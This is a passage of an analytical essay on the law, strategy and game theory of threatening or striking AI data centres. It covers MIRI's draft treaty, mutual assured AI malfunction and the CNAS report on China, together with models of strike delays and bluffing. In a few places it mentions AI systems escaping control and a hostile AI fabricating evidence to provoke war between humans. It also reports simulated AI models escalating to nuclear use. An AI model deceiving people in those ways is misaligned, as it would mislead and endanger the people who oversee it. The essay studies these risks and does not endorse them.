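Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, American law professors, list three exceptions in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*. A state may use force on another state's territory if that state consents, if the Security Council authorises it, or in self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack.

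In a 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice reasoned that declaring a readiness to use force is illegal if using it would be. A public warning to Norland would therefore be lawful only if the strike itself would be. This is awkward for a treaty that relies on announcing the threat well in advance, although governments have often made such threats without legal penalty.

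Article XII relies mainly on the right of self-defence, which Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves "if an armed attack occurs". Its drafters cite Article 51 and argue that superintelligence could arrive too fast for states to wait. Governments that accept self-defence before an attack usually appeal to the *Caroline* case. In 1837 British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

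Norland's training run would be hard to fit under this standard. Norland is not planning to attack anyone, and the feared disaster would be an accident that also killed its own people. Members would have had months to use sanctions. Most strikes under Article XII would be preventive in the sense used earlier, even though the draft calls them pre-emptive.

Corn and Jensen conclude that China's AI development is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. They were writing about competition between the two countries and do not address the risk of extinction, which is MIRI's premise. A government with strong evidence that a training run would kill everyone within days could make a much better case that the threat was imminent, but it would still have to explain why an accident counted as an armed attack.

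The milder measures in Article XII are easier to defend legally. Refusing to sell chips or issue visas generally does not count as a use of force. Corn and Jensen think that secretly corrupting a rival's training data usually wouldn't either, but it could still break the rule against coercive interference in another state's affairs, depending on what the saboteur meant to achieve.

The clearest legal route to a strike is through the Security Council, which could declare Norland's project a threat to peace, order Norland to stop, and authorise force if it refused. The United States and China hold two of the five vetoes, so a coalition led by them would only have to avoid a veto from Britain, France or Russia. The draft lists an appeal to the Council among the steps to try first, but members could act without its approval.

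The treaty cannot supply that authority itself. Under the ordinary law of treaties, an agreement does not bind a state that has not accepted it. Norland never promised to stay below 10²⁴ operations or agreed that a proper Protective Action is not aggression, so it could call the strike an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. Members also cannot authorise one another to do what the Charter forbids, because under Article 103 the Charter prevails over any conflicting treaty.

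Strikes on members would be easier to justify legally than strikes on non-members, because members would have consented to Article XII by joining. But lawyers could dispute whether consent given years earlier still counts if the government objects to an imminent strike. The draft would also keep countries that withdraw subject to Protective Actions. They must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable their clusters, and after that their earlier consent would be a weak basis for attacking them.

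### Osirak and the idea of a defensive coalition

In his clarification, Yudkowsky accepted that most international agreements bind only their signatories and that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to declare that it would strike non-signatories. He cited Israel's destruction of the Osirak reactor as a precedent, writing that Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait if Israel had not destroyed it.

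Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor is not a precedent for enforcing a treaty against a state outside it. No treaty authorised the raid, and the Security Council condemned it. Iraq also belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Israel was not punishing it for staying outside. Yudkowsky's historical claim about the raid is doubtful too, since the raid may have prompted Iraq's secret weapons programme. Israel was punished only lightly, which is some evidence that a coalition could also strike without legal authority, but that would not make the coalition's strike lawful. The MIRI draft does not cite Osirak.

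MIRI has since argued, in *The Coalition* (2025), that the agreement would most resemble a military alliance between rivals who face a common enemy. Athens and Sparta fought together against Persia, and Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. Winston Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, backed the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it in 1941. On this view, the United States and China could cooperate without trusting each other, provided both were frightened enough.

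The comparison helps explain why such rivals might sign, but it does less to justify a strike. In those three cases the enemy had already invaded another country, which is when the right of self-defence is clearest. The allies also agreed on who the enemy was. MIRI concedes that critics could object that the threat from superintelligence is unclear, not external, or impossible to defeat, and it expects the danger to become clearer with time.

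The essay also argues that deterrence would not be enough, because some governments and companies would want superintelligence whatever the risk. In the earlier threshold calculation, if leaders value superintelligence at 90 instead of 10 because they expect it to bring them unlimited wealth and power, the chance of a strike needed to make them yield rises from 25 to 75 per cent. The threat is needed only for leaders who do not share MIRI's fears, and they are the hardest to deter. MIRI therefore puts more weight on making superintelligence physically impossible to build, mainly by controlling chips.

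### How computing sites differ from reactors

Many of the draft's methods come from nuclear arms control. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across cognitive tasks). One alternative it suggests is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Computing sites differ from nuclear plants in ways that sometimes help an enforcer but more often hinder one.

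The largest data centres are easy to find. Scher and colleagues think a country could hardly hide 100,000 chips, because of the size of the buildings and the power they draw. Iran, by contrast, has an enrichment plant whose exact location inspectors still don't know. Data centres with fewer than about 1,000 chips are no longer easy to find.

There would be much less time to act against a data centre than there was against Osirak. Even the most alarming estimate was that Osirak would need ten weeks to make plutonium for one bomb, whereas a monitored data centre that lawfully runs existing models already has the chips it needs to train new ones. The drafters admit that this could leave little time to intervene. If members destroyed the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, a cheat might need a decade or more to catch up, but everyone would lose the services the chips provide. MIRI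 prefers to keep the chips and monitor them. One safeguard is to connect them with slow cables, because training a model requires far more data to pass between chips than running a finished one does.

Civilian use also makes inspection more intrusive. Nuclear inspectors can weigh and measure material, but data-centre inspectors may have to read code, monitor power and network traffic, and rerun declared work to check that the results match. Under the draft, members should avoid housing AI chips with other computers because mixed sites are harder to inspect. Separation would also protect some of the computers that banks and hospitals rely on in a strike on the chips.

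A trained model is a file that its owner can copy. If Norland sent its finished model abroad before any aircraft arrived, destroying the data centre would achieve little. A strike would therefore have to come before training finished, much as Begin believed that Israel had to bomb Osirak before the reactor started up. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and had released many of them for anyone to download. Nobody can recall those models, so the draft bans only large-scale further training of them.

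The number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability also falls by a factor of three each year, according to an estimate that the drafters use. Uranium enrichment has never become easier at anything like that rate. After four years, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 1.2 × 10²², which 16 H100s could perform in nine days. A cluster too small for the agreement to monitor could then train a model that previously required a prohibited cluster.

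For this reason Article VIII also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. This restriction is probably the hardest part of the agreement to enforce, since a few people with ordinary computers could break it, and bombing data centres would not stop them.

Finally, the draft assumes that running existing models is fairly safe, so inspectors can concentrate on training. In August 2025 the drafters judged that current models did not obviously seem able to do research that would greatly speed up the creation of superintelligence. That judgement now looks doubtful, because AI systems do a growing share of the leading laboratories' research. The drafters warned that an agreement reached after models gained this ability would also have to control how people use them, which would require much more invasive monitoring.

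### Government proposals in 2026

MIRI's treaty is still a research institute's proposal. MIRI wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to accept it, and outlined a slower path that begins with hotlines, advance notice of large training runs and voluntary disclosure. In 2026, no government appears to have proposed using force to enforce limits on AI. The best-known official proposals concern human oversight, outside testing and incident reporting.

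## Proposals for the United States and China to threaten each other's data centres

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that the United States and China would each sabotage an attempt by the other to dominate the world through AI. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers do not attack each other because either could destroy the other even after a surprise attack. The threat of sabotage is meant to restrain AI development even between rivals with no treaty, unlike MIRI's Article XII, which would let members of an agreement use force against cheats and outsiders.

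### Why rivals might sabotage each other

The argument starts from the commitment problem. If only one state had superintelligence, it might invent weapons faster than others could copy them, perhaps including defences able to stop a rival's nuclear missiles. It could promise to use this power peacefully, but nothing would force it to keep the promise. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja 2025), a reply to critics, gives the example of Russia, which would be little reassured by such a promise from the United States. A state that expects a rival to gain this power has the motive for preventive war that Fearon described.

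They think the danger would be greatest during an "intelligence recursion", when AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A lead of a few months might then grow until nobody could close it. The developer might also lose control of the systems, which would endanger its allies as well as its enemies.

A rival could interfere with the training of a leading model, which takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a company in a race would rather spend on research.

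A worried state could begin by spying on the project. It might then secretly corrupt a training run or damage equipment, as Stuxnet damaged Iran's centrifuges. The next steps would be overt cyberattacks and finally air or missile strikes on the data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja call this an escalation ladder and think each step would show the rival how alarmed the attacker was and that it was willing to go further.

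They expect states to behave in roughly this way whatever anyone recommends. To make it less dangerous, they advise governments to explain in advance which conduct would lead to which response, keep discussing where the limits lie, and avoid fortifying AI projects in ways that a rival could take as a drastic escalation. They also recommend developing ways for governments to verify each other's conduct, such as inspecting data centres and checking where chips are. Verification could later replace some spying and sabotage.

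*Superintelligence Strategy* advises states not to fortify their data centres but also to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors, and these recommendations partly conflict. A laboratory can secure its model files and still leave its buildings exposed to missiles. But a spy who can corrupt a training run can often copy the model too, so better protection against theft would also make the milder kinds of sabotage harder.

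### Seeing the danger in time

Several critics doubt that a state could tell when to act. Jason Ross Arnold pointed out that governments see little of each other's AI work and that AI systems may improve suddenly. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, and his colleagues warned that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept both dangers but reply that any race to superintelligence would carry them, and that MAIM would reduce them by encouraging openness.

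The first half of that reply is fair, since two governments racing in secret would have many false alarms even without MAIM. The second half is harder to accept, because a threat to sabotage projects that look dangerous gives the other side a reason to hide them or make them look harmless. Iran, for example, has kept inspectors out of its enrichment plants since Israel and the United States bombed them.

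*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that China would probably have time to notice and respond if the United States approached superintelligence over months or years. A sudden jump in AI capability could catch China off guard, though that would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress. A rival can therefore probably follow the general trend, but would have much more trouble learning what a particular data centre was doing in a given week.

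Critics also say that MAIM has no clear red line that would provoke sabotage if crossed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the intelligence recursion is such a line, and that deterrence can work without a precise one. For example, American generals have indicated that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, but rivals still seem reluctant to test the threshold.

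That example shows that a vague threat can deter, but it concerns an attack everyone would notice. If a cyberattack blacked out half of the United States, the only doubt would be about who did it. A data centre running an intelligence recursion, however, would look the same as usual from outside. The recursion might also arrive gradually, as in Schelling's story of the child wading into the water. A company that kept one person to approve each experiment could deny that its research was fully autonomous.

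David Abecassis, who helped draft MIRI's treaty, objected that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years, and that inspections could support earlier limits if waiting for a recursion proved too late. This is reasonable, but inspections would require the kind of agreement that rivals under MAIM have not yet made. Until they do, a narrower form of the objection about red lines still holds, because governments could agree on what a recursion is and still be unable to tell whether one had begun.

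### The risk of escalation

Rehman and his colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance deserves that description more, and that sabotaging it would be self-defence. They expect international norms to change as governments come to understand what superintelligence could do. Existing law is much less favourable to their argument. Corn and Jensen thought China's AI development was extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack.

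They argue that an escalation ladder reduces the danger of war by giving states steps to take before they start bombing. Without one, a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might give up on sabotage and choose preventive war. They also argue that if all other communication fails, a state can use a mild attack to warn a rival that it has crossed a line.

This is hard to reconcile with Hendrycks and Khoja's reply to Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who objected that the victim of sabotage might not know who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja say this doesn't matter, because a state that expects to lose its project has a reason to hold back whoever the saboteur is. The expected loss may give it that reason, but the victim of an anonymous attack can't learn from it which government is alarmed or what that government wants. The victim may not even know that an attack took place,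 since training runs also fail because of ordinary bugs. To use sabotage as a warning, a state has to admit to it, which makes retaliation more likely.

Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis also doubted that governments would have the foresight to act against a rival's AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies would readily spy on such projects and cyber forces would readily prepare to attack them. This is convincing for spying and cyberattacks. But a head of government would have to believe the warnings before ordering a missile strike on Chinese or American soil, and the agencies' routine work is little evidence of when that would happen.

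The argument also depends on how much power superintelligence would bring. IAPS considers it very difficult, possibly even for an early superintelligence, to neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival notices and intervenes. A government that trusted its nuclear forces to survive could let a rival get ahead in AI without fearing conquest, and would have less reason to risk a war by bombing data centres. It might still fear that the rival would lose control of its AI, and nuclear weapons could not prevent that.

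### A threat that only takes the project away

Nuclear retaliation threatens a country with losses far greater than anything it could gain by attacking, whereas sabotage mainly threatens it with the loss of its AI project. Rehman and his colleagues pointed out that a state that voluntarily stops its project loses it too, so it may as well continue and hope to escape sabotage. Abecassis made a similar point.

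The earlier threshold, G/(G + L), makes the objection precise. If the target loses nothing from sabotage beyond the programme itself, L is zero and the threshold is 100 per cent. Money already spent on a wrecked data centre raises L somewhat. With G = 10 and L = 2.5, the target should carry on unless it thinks sabotage is at least 80 per cent likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept this and set a more modest goal. They argue that threats tied to especially risky methods may push a rival towards safer ones, even if it still pursues superintelligence. Protecting the project would take resources away from research. If the rival kept fortifying it and refused to negotiate, it would also reveal its intentions, and other states could then justify stronger measures. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that a state expecting all this would in practice race regardless of the consequences.

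The revised claim is more plausible than the original comparison with nuclear deterrence. A rival might well accept a slower or safer method to protect its project, because it would give up much less than the whole of G. But a state that expects enormous gains from superintelligence, and little harm from sabotage beyond the loss of its project, has no strong reason to stop. Of the objections, this one therefore holds up best against the reply. The stronger measures might deter such a state by raising L, but they would do so by threatening a wider conflict.

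The United States and China may each have an incentive to sabotage the other, even if both would be better off without sabotage. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models their choice as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by harming the other, whatever the other does. If they choose only once, both choose sabotage, although mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth.

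Simple numbers show how this works and what could change it. Suppose each side gets 3 a year if neither commits sabotage and 1 if both do. A side that sabotages alone gets 5, and its victim gets 0. In a single round sabotage always pays better, so both end up with 1. If the rounds continue indefinitely, each side can threaten to answer any sabotage with sabotage for ever after. Restraint then pays as long as

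3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5, where δ is again the discount factor, here for one year. Patient governments with δ = 0.9 would hold back. But suppose there is also a 50 per cent chance each year that the race ends and neither side collects anything more from the arrangement. Future benefits then count for only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and restraint fails. On this reasoning, a truce on sabotage would be hardest to keep when superintelligence seemed closest.

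Other strategists would rather reduce the damage that a rival's success could do. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, propose a strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI) called AGI Rideout. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter any military uses of AI its adversaries develop, rather than try to win the race. Making the industry more resilient conflicts with MAIM, which relies on each side's AI projects staying vulnerable. Rideout seems safer if a country can survive being second, but it offers little protection against a rival's AI that escapes control.

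### The *Superpowers and AGI* report

The idea of striking Chinese data centres reached a much wider public in September 2026. On 27 August, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) by Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama White House. The report examines how American and Chinese leaders might act if AGI were imminent or already existed, without forecasting when it will arrive.

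Stokes makes nine recommendations. One is to run a scenario exercise on when and how Washington might act against a Chinese AGI project. Others are to set up diplomatic channels on AI with allies and China, to find ways to track progress towards AGI, and to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first.

RAND already runs similar exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series in which participants discuss an imagined AI crisis, guided by a simulated national security adviser. Such an exercise does not commit anyone to a strike, and it might persuade officials to rule one out, as Robert Johnson's study of China's nuclear plants may have done in 1964.

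Stokes discussed strikes as an option, including preventive ones before China had AGI. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as saying that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". Stokes thought cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, but he wrote that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries and that officials would have to weigh the risk of a general war. The French site Developpez.com quotes him as calling bombing the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

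Some headlines omitted these qualifications. *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026) phrases the option as an instruction. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) is much closer to what Stokes wrote because it includes the word "consider". Chinesepress.com, a Chinese-language site in Canada, said in its headline that the think tank had proposed strikes, although the article noted that such reports are not government policy. None of these headlines mentioned that the same list of recommendations included talks with China.

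Other parts of the report weaken the case for a strike. CNAS says that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because it would still have to find valuable uses for AGI at an acceptable cost. It also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that it is the guiding aim of AI researchers in Silicon Valley and not of those in China. If both judgements are right, a strike would risk war to delay something that China may not be urgently seeking and that might not give it lasting power.

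CNAS adds that the arrival of AGI might be neither a distinct event nor one that outsiders could observe. This is a serious problem for any threat that depends on China being close to AGI. Even Hendrycks and Khoja call "AGI" a vacuous threshold and agree that threatening sabotage over it would not usefully shape a rival's expectations. China could not tell from such a threat which projects it had to give up, or whether its data centres would be safe if it did.

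### Criticism and a Chinese threat of retaliation

A week after the report appeared, Stokes said at an online event that agencies such as the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence would justify extreme measures, Taiwan's Yam News reported. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, objected that striking data centres over how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness" and could start a war between two nuclear powers.

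Hartung's criticism applies most strongly to the preventive strikes. A data centre that might one day train AGI looks much like one that never will, and China has many of both. Someone who expected AGI to bring permanent Chinese domination could answer that waiting is also reckless. But they would need better evidence than American officials had when they struck the factory at Al-Shifa, because a mistake about a Chinese site could have far worse consequences.

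The sharpest response in China came from Hu Xijin, a former editor of the nationalist newspaper *Global Times* who now comments as a private citizen. Hu Xijin (2026) argued on 4 September that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and respond by hitting American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific region, as well as targets in the United States. He suggested using intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads, and urged China to exceed 1,000 nuclear warheads as quickly as possible.

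He said he wanted to prevent war by making Americans afraid even to think of such a strike. He thought Washington might take the risk if it believed it could destroy the data centres without China responding in kind. His proposal is itself dangerous, because American officers watching an intercontinental missile approach could not reliably tell whether its warhead was conventional, and they might have to decide how to respond before it landed.

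Hu does not speak for the Chinese government, but his article is evidence of how a think-tank recommendation can look from the other side. He noted that officials in both countries avoid discussing such a war in public. He described Stokes as typical of mainstream American scholars who move in and out of government, so he took the report as a sign of what officials might later do. He also wanted Chinese think tanks to publish matching proposals. If they did, American strategists could cite those proposals as evidence of Chinese intentions.

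The lowest steps of the ladder were already in use. In a second article, on 9 September, Hu described a speech in which Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said that the United States would expand its spying on China and regard private AI and semiconductor companies as legitimate targets. On the day of the speech, three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of copying American models by sending them huge numbers of queries. China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that intelligence agencies could start spying on a rival's AI projects without a new doctrine.

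The two governments were also trying to cooperate. Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Yam News, citing Reuters, reported on 6 September that the first formal talks on AI safety were due in mid-September, before a meeting between the two presidents planned for the 24th. The talks were to include cyberattacks carried out with AI. Stokes thought the best likely result was that both sides would call the talks constructive.

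Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence is a natural path to cooperation, because states rarely accept intrusive inspections without a strong reason. The United States and China agreed to talk before the CNAS report and without any announced policy of mutual sabotage, so they evidently did not need such a policy to agree to talks. They might still need one to accept real limits, since a government gives up very little by agreeing to talk.

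### How long strikes would delay a rival

Neither MAIM's supporters nor its critics had estimated how much time an attack on data centres would gain. A quantitative model from 2026 estimates this for the United States and China. In the model, AI progress depends on effective compute, which combines the amount of computing hardware with the efficiency of the methods that run on it. If better methods halve the operations needed to train a model of a given ability, each chip becomes twice as useful for training it.

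The model first sets the effective compute that a dangerous system would require, with one level for AI that can outperform human AI researchers and a higher one for superintelligence. It then projects how fast each country's stock of chips will grow. China starts with about 14 per cent of the world's AI compute and falls to 9 per cent by the date of the attack, assuming tighter controls on imports, smuggling and remote access. The model also makes progress in methods depend on compute, since researchers need chips to run experiments. An attack removes some of the hardware, and the delay is the extra time the country then takes to reach the required level.

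| Attack | Effect on the rival's progress |
|---|---|
| Existing data centres only | Very short delay, even after losing up to 90 per cent of compute |
| Chip supply only | Much longer delay if early, little if late |
| Both together | Peak delay not much longer, but the attack stays useful for longer |
| Both, with continued attacks on new data centres | Longest delay |

The fast growth of the chip stock explains the surprising first result. Suppose, in a simpler case than the model's, that a country's stock triples every year and an attack destroys 90 per cent of it but leaves the chip factories alone. After one year the country has 2.1 times its original stock instead of 3 times, and after two years it has 8.1 times instead of 9. It reaches the stock it would have had after one year about three months late, and the stock it would have had after two years about one month late. The delays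 are short because the factories make most of those chips after the attack.

For the same reason, damaging the supply of new chips delays a country for longer than destroying its existing data centres does, nearly ten times as long at the peak. But this delay shrinks as superintelligence approaches, because by then the country has already installed most of the chips it needs. The attack is therefore most effective years before anyone could show that it was necessary. Kreps and Fuhrmann found the same problem with early strikes on nuclear programmes.

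In none of the scenarios does an attack in the last year before superintelligence delay a rival by more than three years. The author suggests thinking of attacks in general as delaying a rival by one to five years. Five years is also the longest delay that Johnson expected from bombing China's nuclear plants.

A government could also recover much of the loss by pooling the surviving chips. In the model, it might give 90 per cent of them, and of all later chips, to its leading AI company, which would use them only for research and development. Suppose that before the attack this company had a quarter of the country's compute and used 37 per cent of that (the model's figure) to serve customers. That left about 16 per cent of the national total for research. If an attack destroyed four-fifths of the country's compute, the company would receive 90 per cent of the remainder, or 18 per cent of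 the old total. It would have slightly more compute for research than before, though ordinary businesses would have lost nearly all of theirs.

In the model, pooling chips nearly cancels the delay from a combined attack on data centres and chip supply. After an attack on supply alone, pooling can leave the leading company better off than if nobody had attacked. Governments might pool their chips anyway once they took superintelligence seriously, but an attack would give them a strong reason to do it at once.

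A combined attack would also have to destroy dozens of sites. The author thinks a state would consider strikes only if it was sure its rival was about to reach superintelligence, expected the rival to use it aggressively, and could accept the likely retaliation. A small raid would make retaliation easier to accept but, judging by the model, would achieve little.

The threat is also less mutual than MAIM's name suggests. China would have to destroy far more compute than the United States would, and its armed forces are less able to fight at a distance. China also relies heavily on imported chips, so attacking the American chip supply would damage its own. The author considers a Chinese first strike almost infeasible and an American one extremely difficult. China might still be able to deter the United States with cyberattacks or the kind of retaliation that Hu described.

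### Which assumptions matter

The most important assumption is that the country under attack keeps building at the planned rate. Private investors might refuse to fund data centres that an enemy had just shown it could destroy. Pure Data Centre Group paused its Middle Eastern investments after Iran's attacks on the Gulf, which were tiny by comparison. Unless the government replaced the lost investment, the delay could be much longer than the model's estimate. A government frightened enough to pool its country's chips would probably find the money, but it might not find the builders and electricity during a war.

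The estimates also assume that AI research speeds up as AI systems take over more of it. Better methods can then make up for missing chips, which keeps the estimated delays short. If research depended more on large experiments and less on ideas, losing chips would cause longer delays. The three-year limit applies only to an attack on compute and does not rule out longer delays from damage to other parts of an AI project.

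Some uncertainties affect the figures but not the pattern. Data on Chinese computing are sparse, so the estimate of China's share could be wrong. The figures also rest on the assumption that companies will keep concentrating their chips in very large data centres. If companies spread their chips out, an attacker would have to hit more sites to destroy the same amount of computing power.

Leaving out the war itself probably matters more than either. The model calculates what happens after an attack has destroyed a given share of compute. It doesn't estimate whether the attacking forces would get through, or how retaliation would affect the attacker's own AI industry. A war between the United States and China could delay AI development in both countries for many years by wrecking their economies, but hardly anyone would regard that longer delay as a success for the policy.

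The time gained by a strike might also be less useful than the same delay without one. People worried about losing control of AI want a delay so that researchers can make it safer. After a strike, the rival would probably scatter its projects among protected sites under military supervision and work first on abilities that could defeat the attacker. Safety research would then have to compete with preparations for the next attack.

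Repeating the attacks whenever the rival built new data centres would delay it for longer, but would amount to a continuing war against a nuclear power. The author concludes that strikes on compute cannot keep a determined state from superintelligence indefinitely, but does not reject AI deterrence as a whole. Cyberattacks or economic sanctions might be enough to stop a government from automating its AI research. MAIM would rely on these milder measures first, but nobody has good estimates of how well they would work.

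## Whether the threat may be a bluff

If an attack on a rival's data centres would gain only a few years and might start a war, a government may want the influence of a threat without intending to carry it out. Advocates of a treaty on AI warn against bluffing, but the theory of threats does not rule it out. Some critics think a treaty should not mention force at all.

### Meaning the threat and saying so

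Yudkowsky has argued since 2023 that governments must mean the threat and state it plainly. He made the argument again in 2026 in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The essay condemns such attacks and contrasts them with lawful force, which should be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". Just as people who pay their taxes know that the police will not come for them, a state that builds no forbidden data centre should know that nobody will bomb it.

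If North Korea, for example, stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would have diplomats tell its government that it was terrifying the United States and China, and that the two countries would destroy the site with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would retaliate with nuclear weapons, but he would accept the risk.

He wants plain words because wars often start when one government fails to foresee that another will fight. He cites the view that Hitler read Britain's 1939 warnings about Poland without help from his diplomats and took the polite wording as conciliatory. Saddam Hussein may have made a similar mistake before he invaded Kuwait in 1990.

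These examples show that a government that intends to fight should say so clearly. They are weaker evidence about bluffing, because Britain did mean to fight in 1939. The better argument for sincerity is that an ordinary bluffer can back down when defied and lose some face, whereas on Yudkowsky's premises a coalition that backs down may let someone build a machine that kills everyone. Leaders who believe that have no reason to bluff, because they would rather strike than accept that risk. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that even a sceptical ruler would hesitate to test major powers that sincerely feared for their lives.

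But being believed does not always calm a crisis. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a tournament of simulated nuclear crises between AI models. When Anthropic's model Claude played against itself, the two sides had the highest mutual credibility of any pairing, yet they used nuclear weapons by turn 4 and the game ended on turn 7. One pairing of language models is weak evidence about governments, but it is a reason not to assume that two sides who believe each other's threats will both hold back.

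### Being believed without meaning it

The case for bluffing is that a successful bluff prevents the forbidden project without a strike. A bluff can succeed because the target complies if its own estimate of the chance of a strike exceeds the compliance threshold, G/(G + L), whatever the threatener intends. Assad gave up his declared chemicals in 2013 under a threat that Obama might have been unable to carry out, and it is still unclear whether the Soviet hints of 1969 were a bluff.

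Treaty members could therefore sign a force clause and privately hope, or even decide, never to use it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) gives one reason to expect that they would never have to. It treats the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer that all states hold back but will hold back only if it expects the others to. It argues that once leaders understood the danger, the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough". That seems right for such leaders, but a force clause exists mainly for leaders who don't understand the danger.

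In practice, bluffs and sincere threats aren't clearly distinct, because a government that signs a force clause can't know what its successors will do in 20 years. The target of a long-lasting treaty has to estimate how likely a future government is to act, and the current government's sincerity is only part of the evidence.

### Leaving force out

The third position is that a force clause does harm whether or not the threat is a bluff. The clause may give a member an excuse to attack a rival it already wanted to weaken. MIRI's draft forbids this, but provides for a review only after the strike. One critic of the 2023 essay suggested that a hostile AI could fabricate evidence of secret clusters to make its human opponents fight each other.

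The same critic imagined China giving the United States six months to ban AI research or face air strikes on Silicon Valley. Washington would almost certainly refuse, partly because giving in would invite further ultimatums. It would probably also hide its data centres and speed up its research. Iran's plant inside the mountain at Fordow suggests that the concern about hidden facilities is realistic.

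A force clause may also keep states out of the treaty, since members would have to list their computing sites. The Non-Proliferation Treaty attracted 191 members without a clause allowing one member to bomb another. Many people would also think it plainly wrong to bomb a small country that wants an AI model for medical research and never promised to limit its training runs.

These are serious drawbacks, but leaving out the clause would not remove the threat. Israel and the United States bombed Iran without a treaty that authorised them to. A clause that demands evidence, a public statement and a stopping point might restrain strong states more than having no clause would. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) acknowledges that deterrence would raise the risk of escalation, but notes that an uncontrolled race would too. It also predicts that any such deterrence would be temporary, because better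 chips and methods will keep making dangerous AI easier to build.

### How much bluffing a target will tolerate

Suppose that a share r of enforcers would really strike a violator, and that these always make the threat. The others would never strike, but they bluff with probability b. The target can't tell the two kinds apart. Among the enforcers that threaten, the share that will strike is

r/(r + b(1 − r))

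The target complies if this share is at least G/(G + L), where G is what the project is worth to it and L is how much worse off a strike would leave it. Rearranging gives the most bluffing that the threat can survive:

b ≤ rL/(G(1 − r))

With r = 0.1, G = 10 and L = 30, the limit is 3/9, or one third. Out of 100 enforcers, 10 threaten sincerely and 30 of the other 90 bluff. So 25 per cent of threats are real, which is exactly the threshold at which the target gives way.

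If half of the insincere enforcers bluff, there are 45 bluffs for every 10 real threats. Only 18 per cent of threats are then real, and the target defies them all. Because the bluffs have made real threats less credible, sincere enforcers must carry out strikes that a threat alone would otherwise have made unnecessary.

The limit depends heavily on the other numbers:

| Situation | Highest rate of bluffing the target tolerates |
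|---|---|
| Starting case (r = 0.1, G = 10, L = 30) | 33% |
| Twice as many sincere enforcers (r = 0.2) | 75% |
| A quarter or more of enforcers are sincere | 100% |
| The target sees a 20% chance of attack even if it complies | 17% |
| The target values the project at 90 | 4% |
| A strike costs the target little beyond the project (L = 2.5) | 3% |

The last two rows, which use the earlier figures for superintelligence and for sabotage under MAIM, are the most relevant to AI, and in both the target would call almost any bluff.

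The formula does not explain why enforcers would keep within the limit. Suppose a bluffer gains V if the target yields and loses K if the target calls the bluff. Bluffing is worthwhile if the target yields with a probability above K/(V + K). If K is zero, any chance of success makes bluffing worthwhile, so every insincere enforcer will bluff. In the starting case, only 10 per cent of threats are then real, and targets ignore them. Threats therefore remain effective only if bluffers lose something when their bluffs are called.

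The model is crude because real enforcers do not come in just two kinds, and no target knows the value of r. It also covers only one dispute, whereas much of the damage from a called bluff would come in later disputes.

### What a called bluff costs

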